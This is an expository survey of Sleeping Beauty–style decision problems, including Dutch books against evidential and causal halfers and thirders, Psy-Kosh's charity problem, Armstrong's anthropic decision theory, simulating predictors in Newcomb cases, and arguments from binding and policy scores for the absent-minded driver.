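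To do this, the bookmaker has to know which intersection is the first. If he makes the offer at both, the passenger loses $7 when the car turns off at the first and $40 when it turns off at the second, but gains $60 when it goes to the end, for an average gain of $1.50. *The Forgetful Passenger* adds that buying the $30 ticket at one intersection is better whatever the passenger does at the other. Someone who knows no more than the passenger can't exploit his change in valuation.

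Aumann, Hart and Perry give a second example, without absent-mindedness, in which the passenger's probability of reaching the prize is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 later. A journey with three equally likely routes would have this feature if one route passed only a white signpost, one passed only a black signpost, and the third passed both and led to the prize. Whichever signpost the passenger sees, he can rule out the route that passes only the other one. On the third route he sees both, but he has forgotten the first by the time he sees the second.

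### Rooms of different colours

Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential choosers uses a similar arrangement. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. A fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the two rooms have opposite colours. He offers no bet in a grey room.

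| | Tuesday room is grey | Tuesday room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | +22 | −20 |
| Monday ticket | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday ticket | no offer | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

When Beauty wakes in a white room, it may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders should both give each case a probability of 1/3, since she wakes twice whatever happens and never sees a white room more than once. A causal Beauty values the ticket at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses it.

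An evidential Beauty may reason that if she buys in a white room, she also buys in a black one, because nothing about the bets favours either colour. She therefore expects to win twice if the second coin lands "opposite", and values buying at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She reasons the same way in a black room, so she always buys and loses 2.

While she is in the white room, she counts the win from her black-room ticket when both colours appear, but not the loss from that ticket when black is the only colour that appears. She ignores that loss because she can see that her room is white. Before the experiment she would have counted it, and the policy of buying in every white or black room would have scored −3.

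#### Ways out for the evidential chooser

This is consistent with the earlier result about evidential choice and double halving. In that result, an agent's present decision affected its expectations only about decisions in the same information set, and white and black rooms are different information sets. An evidential Beauty who links only the decisions she can't tell apart would refuse the ticket, as a causal Beauty does.

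Conitzer finds this restriction hard to justify. If you see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, you will expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless you know of a relevant difference. Beauty could even have had a brain examination showing that room colour does not affect her decisions. The link between her decisions in the two rooms does not have to be perfect. If buying in the white room raises her probability of buying in the black room by r, she values the ticket at −2 + 6r, so she buys whenever r is above 1/3.

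Beauty might also avoid the sure loss by changing her beliefs. Conitzer considers a suggestion based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a reference class, a group of observers or moments. Someone using one reasons as if she, or her present moment, were drawn from that group. If Beauty puts the white and black wakings in one class and leaves out the grey ones, then in a white room she gives "grey" a probability of 1/2. An evidential Beauty would then value buying at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, which is the policy's score. But the only apparent reason to leave out the grey wakings is that the bookmaker makes no offers in grey rooms, and her beliefs about a coin shouldn't depend on where someone offers her bets.

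Conitzer's explanation is that evidential choosers and halfers each make a mistake, and that the mistakes usually cancel out in an agent who is both. An evidential chooser counts the effect of one decision several times, and a halfer gives too little weight to coin results that lead to several indistinguishable wakings. The mistakes cancel out only if the wakings at which the agent would choose alike are exactly the ones she can't tell apart. In the coloured rooms, she would choose alike at two wakings that she can tell apart, so only the overcounting remains.

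The same bets produce a sure loss even when nobody forgets anything. Suppose one woman wakes in the white room and another in the black room, with a shared account and no way to communicate. If each takes her own choice as evidence of the other's, both buy and the account loses 2. Conitzer accepts that a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than an individual one, because rational players can do badly together in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the two women, unlike those players, want the same thing.

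### A book against causal thirders

The causal thirder, who uses causal decision theory (CDT), avoids all of the books described so far. In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020), Korzukhin claims to have found one that works against her in a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty. Together with Briggs's book against evidential thirders, it would mean that a thirder is exploitable whichever decision theory she uses, which would favour halving. Together with Hitchcock's book against halfers, it would mean that anyone who reasons causally is exploitable, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. Korzukhin thinks the problem arises because causal decision theory lets the value of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence her choice.

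Conitzer's proof covers every additive game, so a book against causal thirders has to break one of the proof's conditions. A variation on Three Awakenings shows how Beauty can lose money when payoffs are not additive. Suppose the researchers subtract $150 from each payoff. Beauty then gains $50 if she always presses Left and $150 if she presses Right once, but loses $150 if she presses Right twice and $50 if she presses it three times. If she assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing Right at the current waking looks $100 better than pressing Left, whichever button she presses at the other two. She therefore presses Right every time and loses $50, when she could have gained $50 by always pressing Left.

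This example fits Korzukhin's diagnosis. If Beauty is certain that all three choices will match, she knows she won't press Left once and Right twice. Yet when she expects to press Right at the other wakings, the $150 loss attached to that outcome keeps her from pressing Left.

A causal theorist can reply that an option isn't impossible for someone who is still deciding whether to take it. The earlier theorem also helps somewhat, because the best policy is stable for a causal thirder. If Beauty can randomise and plans to press Right with probability about 0.15, she has no reason to depart from the plan, and it earns her about $71 on average. If she can't randomise, she can't avoid the loss this way, because a Beauty who expects to press Left elsewhere will want to press Right now.

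Causal agents can lose money even when they forget nothing. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case derived from Newcomb's problem in which a causal agent makes a single choice that loses money on average. They then extend it to a Dutch book with choices at different times. Their argument therefore applies to causal reasoning generally and doesn't count against thirding in particular.

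### From losses to beliefs

These Dutch books test a belief rule and a decision theory together, so a loss doesn't show which is at fault. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* gives another reason for caution, which is that false beliefs can improve an agent's results. Conitzer begins with a game by the philosopher James Shaw that seems to favour halving. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses Left or Right each time.

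| | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left every time | $400 | $100 |
| Right every time | $200 | $200 |
| Left on Monday, Right at least once later | not possible | $200 |
| Right on Monday, Left at least once later | not possible | $100 |

Always pressing Left is worth $250, and always pressing Right is worth $200. A causal thirder gives probability 1/5 to each possible waking. If she expects to press Left at her other wakings, she values pressing Left now at $160 and Right at $180. If she expects to press Right at the others, the values are $180 and $200. Right is worth $20 more in both cases, so she presses it and ends up with the worse policy. A causal halfer presses Left.

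Conitzer argues that this is not evidence for halving, because the same thing happens in Three Awakenings, where there is no coin to disagree about. He then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, Beauty plays Three Awakenings with its original payoffs, and on tails she gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times either way, so she should clearly give heads a probability of 99%. With that belief, a causal Beauty who can't randomise presses Right every time. If she mistakenly gave heads a probability of 1%, she would press Left every time and get a higher expected payoff, so a higher payoff doesn't show that a belief is correct.

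Conitzer's result that thirders who use causal decision theory always get the best score in additive games avoids this problem. He thinks the result supports thirding, but not decisively. A halfer can adopt a form of evidential decision theory, or she can deny that, once awake, she should still care about maximising the expected payoff she calculated beforehand, and accept that her present beliefs sometimes favour a different choice.

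Conitzer also considers whether a different kind of agent would give a cleaner test. Suppose Beauty cares only about the next few minutes, and the researchers pay her in chocolate as soon as she chooses. In an additive game, her other wakings then make no difference to her, so her choice should reveal her current beliefs. But she doesn't care about the total across her wakings, so the policy's score can't serve as a standard for her choices. Conitzer doubts that betting with her would reveal much more than asking her what she believes.

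## Policies for duplicated observers

People who remember everything can face the same conflict between planning and deciding if they act as a group. The standard example is Psy-Kosh's problem, named after its inventor's online pseudonym. Ten people want to raise as much money as possible for a charity. An organiser sends them to separate rooms, tosses a fair coin and randomly picks one decider if it lands heads or nine if it lands tails. He tells each person whether they are a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then answers yes or no.

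| Deciders' answers | Donation on heads | Donation on tails |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All no | $700 | $700 |
| Mixed | not possible | nothing |

If the group agrees beforehand to say yes, the charity gets 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 1,000 = $550 on average. If the group agrees to say no, the charity gets $700, so saying no is the better plan.

Now one of the ten learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so by Bayes' rule she gives tails a probability of 9/10. If she assumes that every decider will answer as she does, saying yes is worth an expected 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, while saying no is still worth $700. She therefore wants to say yes, but every decider can reason the same way, and if they all do, the charity receives an average of only $550.

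Halving made linked choice agree with the plan in the driver's case, but it doesn't help here. The decider is a particular person who might not have been chosen, so learning that she was chosen is ordinary evidence about the coin, and halfers and thirders should both arrive at a probability of 9/10.

### What the other deciders say

The figure of $910 assumes that on tails the other eight deciders say yes too. Suppose she treats their answers as fixed instead, and expects each of them to say yes with probability c, independently. Her two options are then worth

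yes: 0.9 × 1,000c⁸ + 0.1 × 100 = 900c⁸ + 10

no: 0.9 × 700(1 − c)⁸ + 0.1 × 700 = 630(1 − c)⁸ + 70

| c | Value of yes | Value of no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 700 |
| 1/2 | 13.5 | 72.5 |
| about 0.71 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 910 | 70 |

If the group planned to say no, she expects c to be 0 and keeps to the plan. One-decision reasoning therefore avoids the reversal without requiring her to give up her belief in tails. But it would also keep her to the worse plan if the group had chosen that one. If she expects the others to say yes, she should too, since a single no would ruin the donation on tails.

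This second stable policy depends on the rule for mixed answers. Suppose the organiser instead follows the answer of one decider picked at random. On tails, each decider's answer has only a 1/9 chance of being followed. Switching from no to yes gains 0.9 × 1/9 × 300 = $30 on average from the tails case and loses 0.1 × 600 = $60 from the heads case, so she should say no whatever the others say. A decider who assumes that everyone will match her still expects $910 from yes, so she faces the reversal under either rule.

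### Why nobody has to forget

Psy-Kosh was responding to a puzzle about copies that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed in 2009. Someone will make 20 copies of you and use an unknown binary digit of π as a coin flip to decide which rooms they wake in. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. The copies in green rooms can all agree to a deal that pays $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red room.

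The deal gains 18 − 6 = $12 on heads and loses 54 − 2 = $52 on tails, so its expected value beforehand is −$20. A copy that wakes in a green room and raises its probability of heads to 9/10 values the deal at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that updates this way would want to modify itself to stop doing so.

Psy-Kosh pointed out that twenty ordinary people could instead draw marbles from one of two buckets, chosen by a coin flip. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and the other holds 2 green and 18 red. Those who draw green face the same choice with the same numbers, so the conflict cannot come from copying, memory loss or anything peculiar about self-locating belief.

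A decider's estimate differs from the planning score because of how she combines her evidence with a shared result. In the charity problem, she is a decider half the time. If everyone's policy is to say yes, the charity averages $910 when she is a decider and 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190 when she isn't, so the planning score is $550. Once she knows she is a decider, she leaves out the cases where someone else's yes costs the charity $600. Each of the nine deciders on tails also credits her own answer with the whole $1,000, although the charity receives it only once.

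Her belief would lead to the right choice if each decider kept the sum in the table for herself and the others got nothing. Before the coin toss, each person would value a policy of yes at 1/2 × 910 = $455 and a policy of no at 1/2 × 700 = $350. Yes would therefore be the better plan, and a decider would still prefer it. Counting nine payments of $1,000 on tails would be correct, because nine deciders would each receive one.

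The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each agent might take only a share of the responsibility. If each of nine deciders claims a ninth of the donation, yes is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. These are the planning scores divided by five, the average number of deciders, so the ranking matches the plan. The correction works when all the deciders' answers change together. It is less convincing for someone who takes the others' answers as given, because her own answer may then determine the whole donation.

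Conitzer's white and black rooms had the same structure, since there too an evidential chooser linked decisions that she could tell apart.

### Choosing a joint policy without locating oneself

Armstrong avoids the conflict by leaving self-locating probabilities out of the calculation. His agents pick the joint policy with the highest expected utility, using the ordinary probability of the coin, their own preferences and the fact that identical agents in identical positions will choose alike. In Psy-Kosh's problem, they say no because the expected value is $700 for no and $550 for yes.

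He calls this anthropic decision theory, after "anthropic" reasoning, which treats one's own existence or position as evidence. He claims only that agents who follow it can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice.

The best joint policy for copies depends on how much they care about one another. Suppose a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads, and two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a ticket that costs x and pays 1 on tails. If everyone buys, the one person created on heads loses x, and each of the two created on tails gains 1 − x.

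If duplicated observers care about their combined total, the policy of buying scores 1 − 3x/2, as it did for Beauty, so they should pay up to 2/3. Agents devoted to an outside cause will pay the same, because on tails the cause receives both winnings.

If they care about the average, two people who each gain 1 − x count for no more than one who does. The policy is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

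and they should pay at most 1/2. So the two groups bet like a thirder and a halfer although they agree about every probability in the calculation.

The second limit assumes that the average covers only the copies. If it also includes n other people who are unaffected by the bet, the loss on heads spreads over n + 1 people and the gain on tails over n + 2. Setting the two equal gives a highest price of

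x = (2 + 2n) / (4 + 3n)

This is 1/2 when n is 0, about 0.57 when n is 1 and about 0.65 when n is 10, and it approaches 2/3 as n grows. Someone who cares about average welfare across a whole country would therefore bet almost exactly like someone who cares about the total. Armstrong compares this dependence on n to the way a halfer's probabilities can depend on which observers she includes in her reference class.

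### Selfish copies

A selfish agent still has to care about some later version of itself, or it would have no reason to decide anything. Armstrong distinguishes two ways of specifying which later versions it cares about. He labels the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be that person.

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person who is physically her, so she is indifferent to what happens on heads if only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about Snow White in that case, because Snow White is the only person with her psychology. If both exist, each kind of Beauty cares only about herself.

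| Outcome when everyone buys | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected utility | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Physical selfishness gives half the value that caring about the total does, so the limit is the same for both. Psychological selfishness matches caring about the average.

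The physically selfish formula can also be written as 3/4 × [1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × (1 − x)]. The expression in brackets is what a thirder would calculate after noticing that she exists. By giving no weight to worlds without her, the selfish agent gets the same result as if she had updated on her existence. Armstrong's method therefore moves the disagreement between halfers and thirders from what an agent believes to what she wants, rather than settling it.

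### Whose plan the copies follow

Armstrong supports these answers with three principles. The least controversial lets an agent commit its later selves to a decision, unless they will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different. On Sunday, Beauty can commit herself for both wakings, but on Monday she can't commit herself for Tuesday.

The created people had no Sunday on which to plan. Armstrong handles their case with the principle that a problem's origin is irrelevant if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. They should therefore act as they would have if an earlier person had planned for them before the machine copied her. To support this, he imagines that Beauty has also forgotten her whole life before Monday. It seems she shouldn't pay to have those memories back before she decides about the ticket, since they wouldn't help her decide. A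 critic can accept this and still ask why someone who never had an earlier self should follow an imaginary one's plan.

Selfish copies want different things, so an earlier self can't simply commit them to a policy. They need the further principle that agents should make the same choices in any two situations with the same possible combinations of decisions and the same utilities for each agent. Identical copies can't choose differently, so Armstrong leaves out the combinations in which one buys and the other refuses.

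He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist may see evidential reasoning in this step. He replies that even causal agents would want others, including their own future copies, to follow the principle, so they could regard it as a deal that benefits everyone. That gives them a reason to make the deal if they can, but it is less clear why a selfish causal agent who is already alone in her room should keep it.

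Applying the theory also requires specifying what the copies care about. Armstrong notes that Beauty might not give up a chocolate on Monday to have three on Tuesday, and that copies newly made by a machine have even less reason to feel loyal to one another. He thinks selfishness isn't a stable concept in these cases, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so. A reader of *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* similarly worries that selfish preferences may be incoherent, because they require weighting one's copies and every weighting has strange consequences. The respondent in the discussion agrees, but adds that the post doesn't prove this directly.

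Armstrong goes further than setting beliefs aside and argues that probability is the wrong tool for these problems, partly because Dutch book arguments don't favor halving or thirding without assumptions about how copies value each other. Psy-Kosh's problem poses a difficulty for this view. The decider's 9/10 is an ordinary, well-supported probability, yet it leads to the same reversal, which suggests that the fault is in how she uses it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* similarly defends thirders who reason evidentially, arguing that a poor fit with a theory of choice is not a good reason to think their updates make no sense as beliefs, though there might be other good reasons.

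#### Agents who are not identical

Identical copies know they will choose alike. To extend the theory to agents who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because both will cooperate if they believe it, while "we will choose differently" isn't because both will respond to it alike. An agent that follows the theory looks for self-confirming linkings and accepts them with any agent that would do the same.

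Suppose the two ticket buyers share a cause, but each independently has a 50% chance of liking a ticket's colour enough to value it at 0.05 more than its face value. Below a price of 2/3, both want the joint policy of buying, and above 2/3 + 0.05 neither does, so their decisions remain linked. Between those prices, if they believed they would choose alike, a buyer who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse, which would make the belief false. Without that belief, neither would buy. They would then choose alike, but only as long as they didn't rely on doing so.

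If the agents want different things, they may disagree about how to share what they gain by cooperating. Armstrong assumes they have already agreed on a method and doesn't supply one.

### Predictors that run copies

A duplicate of the agent may also exist inside a predictor. Cooper and colleagues used this possibility to give a causal agent in Newcomb's problem a reason to take only the closed box. The earlier calculation gave her an even chance of being the predictor's simulation, but a slight suspicion is enough. If she gives this probability s, taking one box gains her

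s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

which is positive whenever s is above 1/1,001.

One model of a predictor who is right 75% of the time in Newcomb's problem uses a coin toss. On heads the predictor fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore decides once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, so her expected gain from taking one box is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying this by the average number of decisions, 3/2, gives $499,000. This equals the difference between the expected payoffs of the two policies at the planning stage, which are $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking two.

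A causal halfer gives a probability of only 1/4 to being the simulation. She still takes one box here, but her rule can fail when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it runs a simulation with probability 0.0015 and otherwise fills the box at random. At the planning stage, the expected gain from taking one box is 0.0015 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = $500. The thirder still expects to gain about $499. The halfer gives 0.00075 to being the simulation and expects to lose about $249 by taking one box, so she takes both.

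#### A twin who responds less directly

The same method can handle agents who are similar but not identical. In another of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice because a drug makes her forget the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 2 if both defect. She gets 3 more if Theodora cooperates, and 2 less if Dorothea herself cooperates.

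Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability q, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

1/6 + 2q² − (4/3)q³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. A simulated Dorothea can change the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). The real Dorothea loses 2 by cooperating.

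Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.19. This policy is stable for a causal thirder who accepts this model. As in earlier problems, some worse policies are also stable. One is always defecting, which has an expected payoff of 2.08. Another is cooperating about 36% of the time, even though it has the lowest expected payoff, about 1.68.

### When causal choice can match the best policy

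A fixed number of simulations can't reproduce every way the world might depend on the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that it can reproduce a given dependence if and only if the response probabilities can be written as polynomials in the agent's action probabilities with no negative coefficients.

For example, suppose an agent takes one of two actions with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, and a predictor responds with probability 4q(1 − q). The predictor always responds at q = 1/2 and never responds at q = 0 or q = 1. A predictor that relied on simulations couldn't do both. To never respond at q = 0 or q = 1, it would have to withhold the response whenever all the simulations chose the same action. But there is always some chance of that at q = 1/2, so it would sometimes fail to respond there.

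If the response varies smoothly with the agent's policy, so that it has a slope everywhere, she can decide whether to make a small change using a model that is accurate only for policies close to the one she expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues also give a belief rule that requires no explicit simulations and gives more weight to being a part of the world that responds strongly to small changes in her policy. With either method, the best policy is stable, by an argument about slopes like the one for the absent-minded driver. If the response is continuous but has no slope at some points, increasingly accurate simulation models still have stable policies that approach the best ones.

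This weakens the idea that the agent is reporting where she thinks she is. A predictor could run extra simulations and ignore them, so many models fit the same behaviour, with the same stable policies but different probabilities that the agent is simulated. She may also have to allow that she might be part of a predictor that runs no simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is sure to act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of yourself. That seems hard to justify for a predictor who works from the agent's genes. They note that, in such a case, an agent who planned causally at any time after her birth would still take both boxes, so the policy they are trying to match is best by an evidential standard.

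A simulated agent must also care about money that only the real agent will receive. Cooper and colleagues assume this by giving every copy the same final payoff. A simulation that is selfish in Armstrong's physical sense would have no reason to help fill the box.

The general result depends on smoothness. In a counterexample without it, an agent has a bottle of wine, which a predictor has poisoned if it foresaw any chance at all that she would drink. Unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poison is worth −100. Her best policy is never to drink. But if she expects to follow it, she should conclude that the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, drinking is worth 1. If she is part of the predictor, nothing she does matters, because the real agent won't drink. So drinking looks better, and the best policy isn't stable.

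She could keep to her policy by believing that the wine in front of her might be poisoned. If she thought the odds of poisoned to safe wine were greater than 1 to 100, drinking would look worse than abstaining. But under her policy, poisoned wine can't appear. Cooper and colleagues prove that no belief rule can avoid this problem if it meets two conditions: it gives zero probability to situations that can't arise, and it gives some probability to being any exact copy that may exist and having a real influence over what that copy does.

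## Reasons for and against judging by the policy

In some cases, such as the poisoned wine, no reasonable self-locating belief leads an agent to its best policy. There are six common arguments that the agent should follow that policy anyway. Most of them depend on forgetting or copying, so it helps to test them on an agent with intact memory as well as on the driver.

### Whether the driver has learned anything

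One argument for judging by the policy is Piccione and Rubinstein's principle that someone who has chosen the best plan should keep to it unless his information or preferences change. Neither seems to have changed for the driver, so he should follow his plan.

He may have learned something, though. He knew where he was in the bar, but now he doesn't know which intersection he is at. Every trip includes at least one intersection, so seeing one doesn't rule out any of the ways the trip could end. But if he uses thirding, seeing one raises his probability of getting home under the plan from 2/9 to 4/15.

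A defender of judging by the policy can reply that the driver chose 2/3 because he expected to lose track of the intersections. Similarly, a hiker who knows that her watch will stop at noon might plan to turn back at a certain bridge. She becomes less sure of the time once the watch stops, but her plan already allowed for that.

Foreseeing a change of belief isn't always a reason to ignore it. The traveller on the bus foresaw that she might hear a bad report, and she should still act on the report if it comes. She can keep to her plan because it already contains the right response. The two sides disagree about whether the driver's plan does too. The principle therefore puts the burden of proof on a driver who wants to change his plan, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

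The principle also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because it allows agents to reconsider a plan once they have learned something. An agent that sees a coin land heads, and will later forget it, has learned something. So has a person who finds out that she is one of Psy-Kosh's deciders. Both may want to abandon the best plan, and the principle doesn't rule that out.

### What the driver can choose

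Another argument for judging by the policy is that an agent should compare only options it can carry out. A driver who can't tell the two intersections apart can't plan to act differently at them. The driver's real options are therefore rules that cover both intersections, and the way to compare rules is by their ex ante scores.

This is true of plans, but a driver already at an intersection might act differently there than at the other one, as Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation allows.

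However, he can't deliberately exit only at the second intersection, because any reason he has to exit where he is applies equally at the other one. Aumann, Hart and Perry disagree with their critics about whether he therefore controls both choices or can only predict that they will match.

The argument is stronger as a point about advice. Suppose someone gives the driver a card with instructions for an intersection. If the card reads "exit", he will exit at the first intersection on every trip and get 0, whatever he thinks he is choosing. The writer can't give different advice for the two intersections, so she can only compare policies. The same is true of a theory of rational choice if its advice depends only on what the driver knows and wants. We can therefore judge the theory's advice by the policy's score, even if the driver can choose only one action at a time. But the driver still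 needs his own reason to follow the advice.

### Locations and states of the world

The next argument comes from Savage's theory, in which states of the world must be independent of the agent's acts. The driver's location depends on his rule for continuing, so it isn't such a state. If expected utility theory applies only to states in Savage's sense, the driver should not average payoffs over his possible locations, which leaves only the calculation he makes in the bar.

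That calculation does meet Savage's condition. Let i and j be random numbers between 0 and 1, i for the first intersection and j for the second, and suppose the driver continues at an intersection if its number is below p. Each pair (i, j) is a state, and its probability does not depend on p. The payoff is 0 if i is at least p, 4 if i is below p but j is not, and 1 if both are below p. Averaging over the pairs gives 4p(1 − p) + p², as before.

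But Savage's condition doesn't rule out every calculation the driver could make on the road. In Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation, he chooses only his present action, which can't change where he already is. His location is therefore independent of the act he is considering, as the condition requires. The argument does count against whole-policy re-planning with a fixed belief, in which the driver varies the rule that produced his belief about his location.

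Nor does every version of expected utility theory require independent states. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act a as

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

where the sum covers the possible worlds w, u(w) is the utility of w, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder. If we fill it with the agent's degree of belief in w given that it does a, we get evidential decision theory, which allows the probabilities to depend on the act. Piccione and Rubinstein mention giving up expected utility maximisation at information sets like the driver's as one possible resolution, but they don't commit themselves to it.

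A related argument is that halfers and thirders can agree on a policy's score, because calculating it requires no belief about location. If an agent can answer a practical question without first settling a disputed one, it should do so.

Judging by the policy is convenient, but that doesn't make it correct. If thirding is right, a driver who follows the plan should assign probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection, and it would be odd for a theory of choice to ignore this. Leaving out the belief can also shift the dispute to another question, as happened when Armstrong's selfish copies had to decide whom they cared about. The argument for judging by the policy is most persuasive for an agent that doesn't know which belief rule is right. It can still be sure how the policies rank, whereas if it judged each decision, it could lose money by pairing its decision theory with the wrong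 belief rule.

### Earning more in the long run

Over 900 trips, the driver can expect about 1,200 if he follows his plan, but only about 1,067 if he adopts p = 4/9, the policy he would keep if he reconsidered his whole policy at an intersection. A rational person should prefer the policy that pays more, so the driver should follow his plan.

Expected utility theory doesn't need repetition to value a risky option, which answers the objection that he may make the trip only once. When he is in the bar, the expected value of a single trip is already 4/3. Repetition only makes the difference easier to see. A thirder might prefer to average the payoff over intersections visited, but the driver is paid only once per trip.

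A more serious worry is that people who do well have not always chosen rationally. In Newcomb's problem, those who take only the closed box usually leave with $1,000,000, and those who take both usually leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore ask causal decision theorists, "Why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends taking both boxes even when they are transparent, since doing so guarantees an extra $1,000. He accepts that most people who make this choice will end up poorer. He is criticizing a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think we should judge the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

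Evidential decision theorists can also do worse than causal ones. Meacham describes a case by Arntzenius in which the Yankees play ten baseball games against the Red Sox and have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential bettor always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she hears that she will win and loses less if she hears that she will lose. She can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a causal bettor always bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. If the evidential bettor chose her policy before hearing any predictions, she would bet on the Yankees too.

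*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) measures how well a decision theory d performs by E(U(d)), the utility an agent could expect if we set its decision theory to d. If the models that agents use to choose their acts are correct, and a decision theory affects utility only through the act it leads to, then causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory, and another theory, which the paper labels PDT, does best of all. The second condition seems to exclude a Newcomb predictor who fills the box according to the agent's decision theory.

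The driver's payoff depends only on where he leaves the highway. If he abandons his plan and does poorly, he can't excuse the result by saying that irrationality was rewarded, as causal theorists usually do in Newcomb's problem.

### Binding oneself

Suppose the driver could buy a device in the bar that fixes his probability of continuing at 2/3. If he expects to re-plan his whole policy using thirding once he is on the road, his score is 1 without the device and 4/3 with it, so the device is worth 1/3 to him. According to the argument from binding, if it is rational to make yourself act in a certain way, it is also rational to act that way without the device. The philosopher David Gauthier is associated with a principle of this kind, that acts are rational if they come from a disposition worth having.

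The driver would pay for the device only if he expected to depart from his plan. If he expects to treat his choice at the other intersection as fixed, he can rely on himself to follow the plan, so the device is worth nothing to him.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) denied that if it is rational to use a device that binds you to an act, it is also rational to do the act unbound. In one of their examples, as Meacham tells it, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. One piece can't change whether the total she accepts is finite or infinite, so accepting each piece looks better whatever she does about the others.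 She therefore eats the whole apple and ends up with −9, when she could have had almost 1 by taking only the first hundred pieces.

Eve forgets nothing. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in certain situations without any flaw in their reasoning. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Her success doesn't excuse bad advice to the original Eve. We can't blame a decision rule for a loss that no rule could avoid without binding, but some rules avoid Eve's loss without it.

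His own example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never had the chance. For each complete strategy CS, the agent computes

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

where ic and iu are its initial degrees of belief and utilities. It then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. A driver who starts in the bar and follows this theory will continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection.

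Even so, a useful disposition doesn't always make the resulting act rational. If everyone expects a shopkeeper to chase thieves into heavy traffic, he may never have to do it. But if a thief does come, running into the traffic still seems foolish. Nobody responds to the driver's disposition, so it benefits him only through what he does at the intersections. This makes the argument from binding more convincing in his case than in the shopkeeper's.

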